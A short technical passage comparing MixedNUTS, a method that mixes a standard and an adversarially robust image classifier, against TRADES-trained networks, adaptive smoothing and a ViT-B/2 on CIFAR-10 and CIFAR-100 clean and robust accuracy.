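On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% accuracy under the adapted attack. The robust network it uses, from Peng and colleagues, scores 93.27% and 71.07% on its own. Mixing gains 1.92 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.36 points of robust accuracy. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where mixing gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy.

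Bai and colleagues also tested whether mixing networks gives a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than changing β. They combined a standard WideResNet-34-10 with one trained using TRADES at β = 6, and compared the mixtures with TRADES networks trained at β = 0.1 and 0.3. The mixtures had a clearly better balance, even when the TRADES network was enlarged to the same total size. But the test used only 1,000 images and included no TRADES network with a β between 0.3 and 6, a range that contains the values of 2 and 3 that worked best for the ViT-B/2.

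An earlier method from the same group, adaptive smoothing, trains an extra network to choose the mixing weight for each image. MixedNUTS has about the same clean accuracy and makes 5.17% fewer errors under attack, without the extra training. The two methods are easy to confuse. Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest clean accuracy gap on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 4.27 points, but that gap implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is the figure for adaptive smoothing.

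A single network has since achieved a better balance. The ViT-B/2 that Wu and colleagues trained at β = 2 has a clean accuracy of 95.21%, almost the same as MixedNUTS, and a robust accuracy 1.51 points higher. That score is self-reported. Bai and colleagues could in principle use such a network as the robust half of a new mixture.
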